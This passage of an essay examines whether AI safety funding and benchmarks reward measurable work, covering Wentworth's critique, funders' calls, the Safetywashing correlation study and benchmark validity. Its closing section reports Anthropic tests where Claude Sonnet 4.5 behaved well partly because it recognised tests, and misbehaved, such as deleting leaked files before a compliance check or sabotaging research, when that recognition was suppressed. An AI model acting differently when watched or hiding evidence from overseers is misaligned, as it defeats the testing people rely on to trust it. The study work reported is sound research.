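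The essay's names thinly disguise real people, but Wentworth offers no evidence about any real decision. A reviewer who rejected most of the essay still agreed that people at AI companies have incentives to believe alignment is easy.

This pressure does not depend on metrics. Sam prefers Paul's theory because it lets him do what he already wants, and he would prefer it even if nobody could score either theory. If Wentworth is right about company leaders, the companies would still favour convenient research after funders stopped using benchmarks. Benchmarks might make the preference easier to defend, since Sam could point to rising scores when someone asked whether his strategy was working.

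### Whether the easy problems are the wrong ones

Wentworth concedes that his selection model allows that the easy problems could be the right ones to work on. The model explains why researchers would gather around easy problems whatever their value, so it cannot show that those problems have little value. He assumes that they do, says he is not trying to convince people who disagree, and refers them to other posts for the detailed arguments.

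The reviewer who rejected most of the essay attacked this assumption, arguing that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability. The reviewer had argued in an earlier comment that choosing tractable problems does harm only if researchers don't also consider relevance. Theorists disagree about what the hard problems are. Paul Christiano, for example, has published a list of 27 disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, although both have worked on alignment for many years. Someone who ignores tractability may therefore spend a decade on a problem that turns out not to matter.

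The reviewer added that many of the supposed hard problems, such as "Nobody knows what is going on inside these models", are observations that give a researcher nothing definite to do. By contrast, a team can start work right away on making a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. In the reviewer's view, the field can solve the hard problems only by turning them into well-defined ones like this.

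Wentworth answers that tractability depends on who is looking at the problem. He reports that physicists who grasp the hard parts of alignment tend to see ways forward where Carol saw none. He is thinking of the kind of people who attended ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, and he says many of them were making progress. This is a fair reply to anyone who calls a problem intractable because recent graduates failed at it. But the evidence is thin, because Bob also feels that he is making progress, and Wentworth thinks Bob is mistaken. The essay gives readers no way to tell the physicists' sense of progress from Bob's.

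### Weak work and the few who do good work

Wentworth writes that his hope that the field would mature and progress faster is "basically dead". Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher, replied that most work in any field is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. He gave the example of research on making AI more capable. He estimated that at least 90% of the papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, contribute nothing towards general intelligence, yet AI has advanced alarmingly fast. So a critic cannot conclude from bad work and bad incentives that good alignment work is missing.

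Wentworth accepted that most work in every field is weak, but complained that in alignment the weak work is also the most popular, so it attracts newcomers and attention. Gao responded that popularity was a poor guide in capabilities research too. Academics largely ignored an early paper showing how language models improve with size, and many disliked GPT-2, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT.

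Gao's examples show that a field can recover from bad taste, but capabilities research had the advantage that larger models worked visibly better, and eventually anyone could try one. Alignment researchers may get no comparable demonstration of what works on superhuman systems until a failure would be catastrophic. Gao's argument also doesn't refute the critics' practical claim. If a few people are doing good work despite the incentives, better incentives might lead more people to do it.

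### Adding one light at a time

Other defenders accept that researchers work where results come easily, and argue that this is how harder problems come within reach. They point to ChatGPT, which was a fine-tuned version of GPT-3. GPT-3 was a larger GPT-2, and GPT-2 used a simplified form of the transformer, an earlier network design that kept one component of older language networks and dropped the rest. Each step looked modest, but together they led to systems that would have seemed impossible in 2014. If the hard parts of alignment need ideas that are still far out of reach, researchers have to start with the steps they can take now, even though much of their work will lead nowhere.

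This history is encouraging partly because it leaves out the many methods that researchers improved bit by bit and then abandoned. At each step toward ChatGPT, researchers could also test whether the new model predicted text better than the old one. Alignment researchers can test their methods on today's models, but a method that passes those tests may fail on a much more capable system.

Wentworth judges incremental work by whether it would still be relevant once people had solved the rest of the problem. Suppose a team finds a way to spot lies by reading one layer of today's models. If the eventual solution involves building models quite differently, the team's method may be worthless. Calling the method part of a larger solution is justified only if somebody knows roughly what the other parts will look like.

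Some critics nevertheless accept that incremental work would eventually succeed, but expect AI to advance too quickly for it. Wentworth told Gao that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as he expects. His objection to interpretability, at least, is mainly about time. Someone who expects superhuman AI in forty years could agree with him about how research progresses and still fund Bob.

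### Many people under different lights

*Look Under the Light Post*, an earlier LessWrong essay by gworley, changes the story so that the man does not know where he dropped his keys. They could be anywhere along the eight blocks between the bar and his house, and one person searching under a single light can cover very little of that ground. The essay argues that alignment researchers can do better because their different skills and interests light up different places, and whoever finds something can tell the rest.

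Suppose there are 50 lit places, each with a 1% chance of containing the keys, and one person is enough to search a place properly. If 50 people spread out, one to each place, they will find the keys half the time. If they all crowd into five places, they will find them 5% of the time, even though everyone is still searching where the light is good.

Wentworth's selection model predicts this kind of crowding. Bob stays in the field because funders recognise his output, and newcomers who want to stay have a reason to produce something similar. So the argument for many searchers defends the field only to the extent that its researchers are spread out. gworley asks readers to choose problems they believe are relevant and that others are neglecting, which is close to what the critics want.

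Spreading out also fails if the keys are somewhere nobody can light. gworley notes that people can build new lights only where they can already see well enough to work. The essay admits that the metaphor is too simple, because alignment probably needs many people to solve separate parts and fit them together, and may have no solution.

### Recruiting physicists and giving them their own venues

Wentworth blames recruitment for much of the problem. He believes most newcomers come through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good. These clubs mainly attract fairly typical science and engineering students, who in his view lack the skill to see how to start on the hard problems. He would recruit people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist. He does not require a doctorate, and does not have one himself.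 He has tried training people instead, and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

The reviewer who defended tractability replied that Wentworth is wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. If these fellows are already highly trained and, as Wentworth says, most of the field is still streetlighting, recruiting more people like them will not be enough. The reviewer thinks harmful streetlighting comes largely from incentives, which affect skilled people as much as anyone else. This is close to Wentworth's own selection model, so the two agree about the cause more than their tone suggests. The reviewer would pay more to researchers whose results are hard for others to assess, and reward people who examine whether a plan would still work for superhuman AI.

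Wentworth also wants the new recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that their peers encourage work on the hard problems. The reviewer similarly favours workshops for progress that ordinary conferences would not recognise. But theorists who judge only each other may come to reward elegant mathematics as uncritically as other researchers reward benchmark gains. ILIAD participants disagreed about the essay, and one, Alexander Oldenziel, complained that Wentworth had not tried to understand the work he was dismissing.

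Without recruiting anyone new, a funder could reduce the loss in Alice's case by paying her for two more months to write down what she tried on ELK and why it failed. The next person to attempt the problem could then start from her notes, and Alice would have something to show for her work.

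## Whether money and people have followed the metrics

The economists' model of a researcher with two tasks and Wentworth's story of Alice and Bob both predict that money and people will drift toward work that someone can score. This is hard to check because funders publish much more about what they want than about what they turn down.

Written selection criteria are the easiest evidence to find. If a funder tells applicants that it will rank them by papers or benchmark gains, premise 1 holds for that funder, at least officially. Premise 2 is harder to test because it requires showing that researchers moved into a topic after a metric for it appeared, and that similar topics without a new metric grew more slowly. The most direct evidence for both premises would be many rejected proposals whose reviewers wrote that they liked the idea but saw no way to tell whether it would work.

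### What recent calls for proposals reward

*A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), offered about $40 million over five months for technical work, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants first sent a 300-word summary, and those who passed that stage sent a research plan, a timeline and a budget. These general requirements did not include a paper count or a target score.

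The call listed 21 research areas. A star marked the eight that staff were especially eager to fund, and a dagger marked three where applicants should expect a high bar. Most of the starred areas suit experiments with a clear result. In a control evaluation, for example, a red team plays an AI system that is secretly trying to sabotage its developer, while a blue team tries to get useful work out of the system and catch any sabotage.

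But a clear test did not guarantee a star. "Unlearning", which aims to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, had none. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to the 21 areas, describes a demanding test for it, in which attackers get full access to the model's internals and try to recover that knowledge. An area devoted to building benchmarks for interpretability also had no star.

Open Philanthropy used daggers to mark conceptual research on the risks from powerful AI, entirely new "moonshot" plans for aligning superintelligence, and new model designs that would be easier to understand. It marked the conceptual research and the new designs because these subjects had attracted more thinkers than their tractability justified, and because its own staff might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. It said moonshots had failed to make clear progress, and it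 required applicants to argue that the central problems were tractable and offered some real-world feedback.

The admission about expertise is the best support for premise 1 in either document, because it means a good proposal could fail if nobody at the funder could recognise it. But the admission describes work that is not legible to a particular group of grantmakers. A metric would help them, but a colleague trained in philosophy might too. The dagger on new model designs shows that the high bar also applied to measurable work, since a team can measure how capable its new model is. If Open Philanthropy was right about tractability, the high bar follows from the same formula that critics use to argue for neglected work.

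The funder also allowed for some work with poor feedback. It asked moonshot applicants for a record of progress in a difficult field with limited feedback, in effect relying on people's past work when their results are hard to check. It offered some of them planning grants of three or six months. It also said that its list of areas favored subjects its evaluators knew and was not a ranking of importance.

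The UK's Alignment Project was more explicit about results. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the AI Security Institute said it would judge whether a proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team was likely to deliver. Actionable research had to have "clear, tangible outputs". Applicants also listed the five most relevant things that they and their collaborators had produced, such as publications, patents, preprints or products. Because of the limit, an applicant with fifty papers had little advantage over one with five good ones, but someone whose best work was confidential advice to a minister would have had trouble filling the list.

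Successful applicants normally receive their money monthly in arrears, after reporting on milestones, and AISI checks the final report against the agreed outcomes. A milestone can be something other than a score, such as a mathematician's draft proof due by March. An official can check that the proof has arrived without knowing whether it makes AI safer. The system is harder on researchers who are still working out which question to ask, because they can't yet say what they will have by a given date.

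Even so, theorists did well in the AI Security Institute's alignment grant round. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, reviewers received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris won a grant to study how rules and incentives could shape the behaviour of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford won another to make it easier to predict what a model will be like after training. All four are well-known professors, so reviewers may have relied on their reputations where the projects were hard to judge.

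AISI has also funded research on what happens when hospitals, energy networks and other essential services come to depend on AI. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, reports 20 grants of up to £200,000 each. According to a listing on Granted, a website for grant seekers, what appears to be the same scheme has a total fund of £8.5 million and favours projects that bring together academia, industry and civil society.

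| Programme | Money | Typical or maximum grant | What applicants had to show, or what helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, technical safety | About $40M planned | $50,000 to $5M | A fit with the criteria for their research area |
| AISI, Alignment Project | £27M available | £50,000 to £1M | Tangible outputs, milestones and up to five earlier outputs |
| AISI, Systemic AI Safety | About £4M awarded | Up to £200,000 | Partners from several sectors |
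| Coefficient Giving, forecasting and sound reasoning | $8M to $10M planned | $100,000 to $1M | Relevant experience and a likely effect on important decisions |

The Alignment Project has far more money than the systemic grants, but this is weak evidence that metrics attract funding. Companies, charities and other governments contribute to the Alignment Project, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and they may care more about alignment. Both programmes also pay for research, so neither would suit a group that wanted to persuade Parliament to pass a law.

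### The closure of the Forecasting Fund

If funders chose work just by whether they could score it, forecasting would have some of the most secure funding in epistemic work, since anyone can check the results later. Coefficient Giving said it valued quantitative forecasts partly because checking them shows whose predictions deserve trust.

The call in the last row of the table covered AI tools for forecasting and for "sound reasoning", such as fact-checkers and tests of whether a model knows the limits of its knowledge. Coefficient Giving was more confident about its plans for forecasting and expected to fund more projects there. Applicants could show relevant experience with, for example, a publication record, a popular app they had built, or work as a forecaster. So far this looks like a mild version of what the critics describe, in which the half of the programme with the clearer metric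 gets more money.

In February 2026, the organisation announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It continued to assess the proposals it had received but expected to support fewer of them than planned. The largest funder in the field had closed a programme whose results were unusually easy to check, which is evidence against the idea that good metrics are enough to attract money. The funder remained interested in epistemic work. CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice that a research centre at the University of Washington posted that March, still listed forecasting and AI for epistemics among the subjects of courses, fellowships and events that the funder would consider.

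In its forecasting call, Coefficient Giving also tried to correct for the pull of metrics at AI companies. It expected the companies to concentrate on tasks that are easy to measure and economically important, so it wanted to pay for qualities they might neglect, such as avoiding subtle errors that would not hurt sales. One of its methods was to create new metrics by funding public evaluations of those qualities, hoping that developers would compete to score well on them.

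### Where researchers have gone

*Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), part of the annual Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, estimates that this research agenda has the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers. They apply simple tools for reading or steering a model's internals to concrete safety problems, and they check their progress on proxy tasks. Their main rivals within interpretability try to reverse-engineer models completely. If about 600 people work on technical safety, which is the guess in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, pragmatic interpretability has between 5% and 10% of them.

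A single year's estimate cannot show that anyone moved. Comparable figures for 2023 and 2024, split by where people had worked before, would show whether researchers left less measurable agendas or came from outside the field. There are signs of movement, though. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Google DeepMind was in effect pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work, the kind that tries to work out how a model computes its answers.

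The earlier rush into mechanistic interpretability is harder for the critics to explain. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy noted that people had found few cases in which interpretability beat methods that ignore a model's internals. Researchers who followed scores would have been slow to enter a subject with that record. Transformer quotes two other explanations. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed the interest to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, joked that the reasons include free pizza, students' need for advisers, and funders' need for people to give money to.

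Open Philanthropy's next step fits the critics' account better. It starred useful applications of interpretability but not toy models or the search for a model's internal concepts. If researchers responded, effort moved toward work whose success is easier to see. It may also have moved toward work that does more good, and counting researchers cannot distinguish the two shifts.

### How the field treats papers

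MATS uses publications to advertise itself and to study its applicants. Pressure to use such quick signals has probably grown. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. Few reviewers can read every writing sample carefully when there are more than two thousand applicants.

MATS also trains people to judge work that has no score. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a placement in which fellows interview outside experts and write about the importance, neglectedness and tractability of projects nobody has started. They also try to interest possible grantees in neglected work. Fellows who do this well may finish the programme without a paper.

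Many established safety researchers do not bother with formal publication. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers far too long in such a fast-moving field. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they have no time to write. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked non-academic researchers why they avoided the usual outlets, they said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine-learning papers, or were too busy.

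This counts against the idea that safety researchers are chasing conference papers, as academics often do, but they may still pay attention to other metrics. Many post preprints, which still collect citations. Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR.AI, observed that researchers have less reason to publish at a conference if their influence depends on likes on Twitter. Others post on LessWrong, where a small community decides what deserves attention.

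The importance of publishing probably depends on career stage. Hobbhahn and Hilton already run organisations, and funders know who they are. A 23-year-old who skips papers because time is short may find that nobody at the next fellowship knows what she has done. So publication could strongly affect who enters the field while having little effect on how its leaders spend their time.

### The complaint that funders prefer research to advocacy

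In 2025 the director of a group that pressed Congress for AI rules accused the main safety funders of neglecting advocacy. He had a stake, because Open Philanthropy had recently decided not to fund his group. He estimated that three people do research on American AI policy for every one who tries to get a policy adopted. He argued that researchers had already produced at least a dozen good proposals that nobody was drafting into bills or explaining to legislators.

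He blamed the backgrounds of grantmakers. From LinkedIn profiles and staff pages at five funders, he counted the equivalent of 19 people with a background in academic-style research and 5 with political experience. He chose the weights himself, counting someone with two to four years in advocacy, for example, as half an expert and someone with about one year as 15%. Even with moderately different weights, researchers would still far outnumber people with political experience.

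The critics' argument that funders pass over hard-to-score work does not quite fit advocacy. A policy paper is no easier to score than a meeting with a senator, because its citations show little about whether anyone in government acted on it. Advocacy also produces things to count, such as meetings held, bills edited and press mentions. If funders do prefer policy papers, familiarity is a better explanation than metrics.

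His remedy is also the opposite of the critics'. He wants safety funders to write scoring rubrics, because he believes they now judge most governance proposals by informal impressions. His model is the grant competitions for homelessness services that he ran for five years, where a programme could earn up to 8 points for providing the apartments it had promised and 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Reviewers could overrule the points if they wrote down why. A rubric would make favouritism easier to spot. But on Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, a group that earned points for meetings with officials would hold more meetings and might take less care over what it said in them.

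The charge of informality is too strong for at least one programme. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* lists a proposal's theory of change (how the work is supposed to lead to the goal), track record, strategic judgement, risks, cost-effectiveness and scale among the criteria. None of these is a count of papers. But the criteria have no published weights, so applicants cannot tell whether an excellent theory of change makes up for a thin track record, and reviewers who are more comfortable with research are free to favour it.

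The director sent drafts of his criticism to all five funders. Several corrected factual errors, but by his account none satisfactorily answered the main complaint. One grant manager replied that making the complaint public could make it harder to recruit politically experienced people. By mid-2025, Open Philanthropy had hired a governance specialist and Longview had advertised for an AI policy expert, which suggests that both saw a gap in their expertise. The director thought these steps were too small and too late.

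### Separating metrics from other causes

Technical research could come to dominate the field for several reasons besides metrics, and they call for different remedies. The simplest is that funders receive few good proposals for other kinds of work. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes a new fund that will cover both technical safety and governance and will tolerate failure. Its founders expect a lot of new philanthropic money and think the field has too few organisations to use it. If they are right, a funder that ignored metrics might still fund mostly technical research.

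Suppose a funder receives 100 technical proposals and 20 institutional ones, and accepts 10% of each. It will make ten technical grants and two institutional ones, even though its reviewers treated both groups alike. Acceptance rates by subject would therefore be better evidence of reviewers' preferences than grant totals. They would still not be conclusive, because people may not apply if they expect rejection, and the institutional proposals may be better or worse on average than the technical ones. Funders could help by publishing the number of applications in each subject and reviewers' ratings of their quality.

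Newcomers' skills could also lead them to measurable work, even without any influence from funders. Someone with a computer science degree can begin an experiment on a language model this week, but may need years to learn how a legislature works. To separate the effects of skills and incentives, a fellowship could offer technical newcomers the same salary and job security for experiments or policy work. If nearly all of them still chose experiments, changing how funders judge results would not lead many people to choose differently.

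Demand from AI companies is another possible cause. Companies hire people to test and train models, and fellows who want those jobs will learn that work. Companies also influence what their own staff study. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that communications, policy and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering. People became reluctant to start projects they did not expect to be allowed to publish. This pressure favours results that suit the company, whether or not they can be measured.

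Sometimes, though, outside funders have reason to leave technical work to companies. In the discussion beneath *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI*, a post introducing the 2025 call, one researcher regretted how little of the list dealt directly with making AI systems do what developers intend. The researcher conceded that such work needs models close to the most advanced and a lot of computing, suits companies better, and yields fewer papers per dollar. The funder may have left these topics out because it wanted papers, or because it didn't want to pay universities for work that companies can do better. Comparing grants for topics that need a lot of computing with grants for equally measurable topics that need little would help distinguish these motives.

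Tax law may account for part of the funding gap between research and advocacy. American charities cannot campaign for candidates and can do only a limited amount of lobbying, and private foundations face a tax on grants that they earmark for lobbying. Both can fund policy research freely. If the law is the main obstacle, we would expect individuals and political organisations that do not face these limits to give a much larger share to advocacy. A fair comparison must include their political spending, which lists of charitable grants leave out.

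A funder could isolate the effect of metrics with a fairly cheap experiment. Staff would write two versions of each of fifty real proposals, one with a numerical target and one that described the same work and its expected benefits without a number. Each reviewer would see only one version of a proposal, chosen at random. If the versions with numbers were rated higher, the supply of proposals, the applicants' skills and the law could not explain the difference. Using reviewers from both research and politics would also show whether expertise reduces the effect, which matters for the complaint about advocacy.

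Such an experiment would test premise 1 but not premise 2, because it would not show what researchers do after a rejection. AISI turned down more than 700 applications in the first round of the Alignment Project. Following the rejected applicants for two years would show whether they kept working on the same questions with other funding, moved to topics with clearer results, or, like Alice, left technical research.

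## Whether safety scores track safety

Premise 3 is the claim that scores capture only part of what lowers catastrophic risk. One test of it is whether people can raise a safety score without making anyone safer. When a developer trains a bigger model and changes nothing else, its mathematics and reading scores usually rise. If its score on a test labelled "safety" rises too, the developer can announce progress on safety without having worked on it. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for benchmarks that allow this in *Safetywashing*.

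### One score for general ability

Ren and colleagues studied 26 chat models that anyone can download, with between half a billion and 180 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They ran each model on 12 capability benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning, and rescaled the results so that every benchmark had the same average and spread.

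Next they used principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising many measurements in a few numbers. It finds the weighted sum of the 12 results on which the models differ most:

capability score = w₁·z₁ + w₂·z₂ + … + w₁₂·z₁₂

Here z₁ is a model's rescaled result on the first benchmark and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. This one score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results, because models that did well on one benchmark mostly did well on the others. Mixtral 8x22B had the highest score, 4.85, and the smallest Qwen model had the lowest, −7.56.

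Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, reversing some scales so that a higher score always meant safer. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1))

In this formula, d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Suppose there are five models and the rankings differ only in the order of the top two. Then Σd² = 2 and the correlation is 0.9, or 90%. If one ranking is the reverse of the other, the correlation is −100%.

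For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. They treat correlations below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
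| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that trick models into breaking rules | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating back the answer the user wants | −66.8% |
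| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. Training compute predicted many of the same scores, and its correlation with TruthfulQA scores was 83.1%.

### Reading the correlations

When a safety score correlates highly with general capability, a better score may reflect a bigger model and no safety work. The property being measured can still matter. For example, a model that repeats fewer medical myths is better for its users, however the improvement came about. Ren and colleagues conclude that such properties are less neglected, and advise researchers to move to problems that will persist as models grow.

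That advice is sound if growth will improve the property far enough and soon enough, but a correlation cannot show either. Suppose the rate of false statements falls with each new model, from 40% to 5%. The correlation with capability would be perfect, but a hospital relying on the latest model would still get a false statement one time in twenty.

Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either. A benchmark that scored models by tossing coins would have a correlation near zero. The figure for WMDP is harder to misuse. More capable models know more about dangerous biology, so a developer who wants a better score has to do something specific, such as making the model forget that knowledge.

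The small sample also makes the correlations in the table imprecise. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 33% is compatible with a true value from about −10% to 65%. That range assumes the models are independent, but eight belong to the Qwen family. The models also differed greatly in ability. Someone choosing between leading models is comparing models of similar ability, so safety training may explain more of the difference between their scores.

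Developers of more capable models might also do more safety training, which would produce a correlation even if capability had no effect. Ren and colleagues partly address this by repeating the analysis on 27 base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chat assistants. Capability still had a correlation of 69.7% with TruthfulQA scores and 70.3% with ETHICS scores. For human-written jailbreaks, the correlation was −79.2% among base models and −31.4% among chat models. Training models to refuse harmful requests has probably weakened the link between capability and vulnerability to jailbreaks.

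The correlations have little bearing on a team that tries two training methods on the same model, since the model's general ability stays much the same. Ren and colleagues accept this but doubt that people will use the benchmarks so carefully. Their example is BBQ, a test of social bias. Some of its questions leave the answer open, which shows whether a model falls back on stereotypes. In others the text supplies the answer, and BBQ presents these as a comparison. Google DeepMind reported scores on this second group as a safety result, although those scores had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

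These results are from 2024 and cover models that developers have since far surpassed. Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking the correlations as training methods change.

### A better metric for the same property

Their remedy is better metrics, not fewer. They illustrate it with calibration, which means how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated model that claims to be 70% sure is right 70% of the time. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, where a lower score is better. In a simple version, the outcome counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the score has two parts:

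Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p·(1 − p)

Here c is the model's stated confidence and p is the fraction of its answers at that confidence that are correct. The first part measures calibration. The second shrinks as the model becomes very accurate, whether or not its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

Suppose model A always claims to be 60% sure and is right 60% of the time, while model B always claims to be certain and is right 90% of the time. A is perfectly calibrated, so the calibration part of its Brier score is zero and its total is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. B is overconfident, but its total is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Lower scores are better, so using the Brier score to measure calibration would rank B above A, even though A is better calibrated.

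Using the square root of the first part alone gives A an error of 0 and B an error of 0.1, which puts them in the right order. Ren and colleagues found that, across chat models on MMLU, a broad exam, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while this calibration error had a 20.1% correlation. On two other sets of questions, the calibration error's correlation rose to 39% and 48%, but it was still much less correlated with accuracy than the Brier score was.

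"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" recommends that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report how closely its scores correlate with capability, and that designers look for safety properties that do not simply improve as capability does. It also recommends that developers claim progress on safety only when safety has improved relative to capability.

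This research only partly supports critics of metrics. Ren and colleagues agree that bad scores mislead, and they suspect that some researchers relabel capabilities work as safety work to win grants, though they offer no data on grant applications. But they call alignment theory a counterproductive guide to research and want measurement to replace it. Their main evidence is that plausible arguments did not predict the correlations. For example, people make much the same case for studying every kind of deliberate attack on a model, but an older test built from misleading text had a correlation of 81.5%, while the jailbreak tests had negative correlations.

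This evidence is too narrow to support the conclusion. An argument that fails to predict a correlation can still point to a real danger, and Ren and colleagues concede that speculation has helped identify possible failures, such as those involving corrigibility. Their study also left out areas without well-established benchmarks, including the detection of hidden backdoors in models, so it cannot show whether work in those areas is useful.

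Several of the authors had helped build the benchmarks they were judging. Some of these did well, including MACHIAVELLI and WMDP, but others did not, including ETHICS, whose lead author, Dan Hendrycks, proposed the study.

### From a prompt to a harm in the world

A benchmark can be independent of capability and still have poor construct validity if its situations are unlike the ones that cause harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and recorded how each was built.

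| Feature | Benchmarks with it, out of 210 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Covers only risks that its designers defined in advance | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or only on pass/fail rates | 166 | 79% |
| Uses isolated, single-turn exchanges | 143 | 68% |
| Grounds its definitions or proxies in an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
| Distinguishes between levels of severity | 36 | 17% |

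Yu and colleagues describe many safety scores as proxies for proxies. Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot might encourage a depressed teenager to self-harm. Testers first turn that worry into a list of prompts, then reduce the model's answers to a refusal rate. The model may refuse every direct request on the list, yet come to agree with the teenager's despair over two hundred messages. A single-turn test would miss this, and two-thirds of the benchmarks in the review use single turns.

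Even for single requests, a refusal rate leaves out how often people make them. Yu and colleagues suggest a correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × how common the request is in real use

Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests about each of two topics, so it looks equally safe on both. If one topic comes up in 1 of every 1,000 messages and the other in 1 of every 100,000, a million messages will produce about 50 harmful answers on the first and fewer than one on the second. To compare the risks, a funder would need to know how often each topic comes up and how much damage each harmful answer does.

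Yu and colleagues convert one benchmark score into an expected legal cost. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, failed 0.6% of the copyright tests in a jailbreak benchmark. They multiplied this rate by rough estimates of how often users attempt jailbreaks (1% of queries), how often infringement leads to legal action (0.2%), a medium-sized service's traffic (3.6 million queries a year) and average damages (about $31,600). The expected cost was roughly $10,000 a year. They present this as an order-of-magnitude illustration, but it shows what information is needed to connect a score to a result that people care about.

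Nobody can complete the same calculation for catastrophic risk. Copyright cases leave court records, and researchers can sample ordinary conversations to see what people ask for, but there are no records of AI systems escaping human control on a large scale. Without them, researchers can't estimate how often a failed test leads to disaster, so the last step from score to harm depends on an argument about how the disaster would happen.

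The review is stronger evidence that the benchmarks lack support than that they are wrong. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and call their exact counts indicative. They did not test whether single-turn benchmarks predict harm less well than longer ones, and a single question may be enough to find out whether a model knows a dangerous fact. A definition that cites no established framework may still be good, but it gives a funder less reason to trust that a higher score means less harm.

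Benchmarks outside safety share this weakness. *Measuring What Matters*, an Oxford-led review of 445 language-model benchmarks (Bean et al., 2025), found problems in how researchers define what they are testing, choose tasks and score the results. Safety tests have the further difficulty that people disagree about what counts as harm. Yu and colleagues warn that "legible metrics satisfy multiple stakeholders" while neglecting what matters most to the communities affected. In the earlier case of fairness metrics, the stakeholders they mention are scholars, businesses, advocates and the media.

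### When a model recognises the test

A test can also lose validity because the model behaves differently in it than in real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which reports on the testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, describes an attempt to measure this effect. One test set had 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior. In one, the model has leaked a company's techniques to students, and a compliance check is about to find the files. The model could delete them during a maintenance window without leaving a record.

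Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the 100 scenarios, while an earlier model, Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11%. But in more than 80% of cases Sonnet 4.5 also wrote that the situation looked like a test, and it might have behaved well because it suspected one.

Anthropic's researchers searched the model's internal activity for patterns associated with tests, fiction or suspicious content. They found some by comparing the activity on contrasting sentences, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one. They found others with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits internal activity into separate features. They then suppressed one pattern at a time and reran the scenarios.

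The model mentioned being tested much less often, whichever pattern the researchers suppressed. Suppressing some patterns also made it misbehave, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios. For most patterns, the rate was zero or between 1% and 5%. The model never misbehaved when the researchers disturbed ten randomly chosen features by the same amount, so interference alone did not explain the misbehaviour.

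Two other test sets gave different results. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 always mentioned being tested and never misbehaved. Suppressing the patterns led it to misbehave in one or a few of them, whereas Sonnet 4 ordinarily misbehaved in more than 40%. In the set about financial crime, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested only 10% of the time and never misbehaved, with or without suppression.

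Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, and that the model has also genuinely improved. The sabotage result supports the second claim well, because the gap between the two models remained large. The first test set is less clear. 100 scenarios are too few to distinguish a rate of 8% or 9% from 11%, but the lower rate was also the worst result from many attempts, and nobody suppressed the same patterns in Sonnet 4. Anthropic also says that suppression may have impaired the model's reasoning, or that the patterns may have mixed suspicion of a test with ethical restraint, though it thinks the latter is unlikely.

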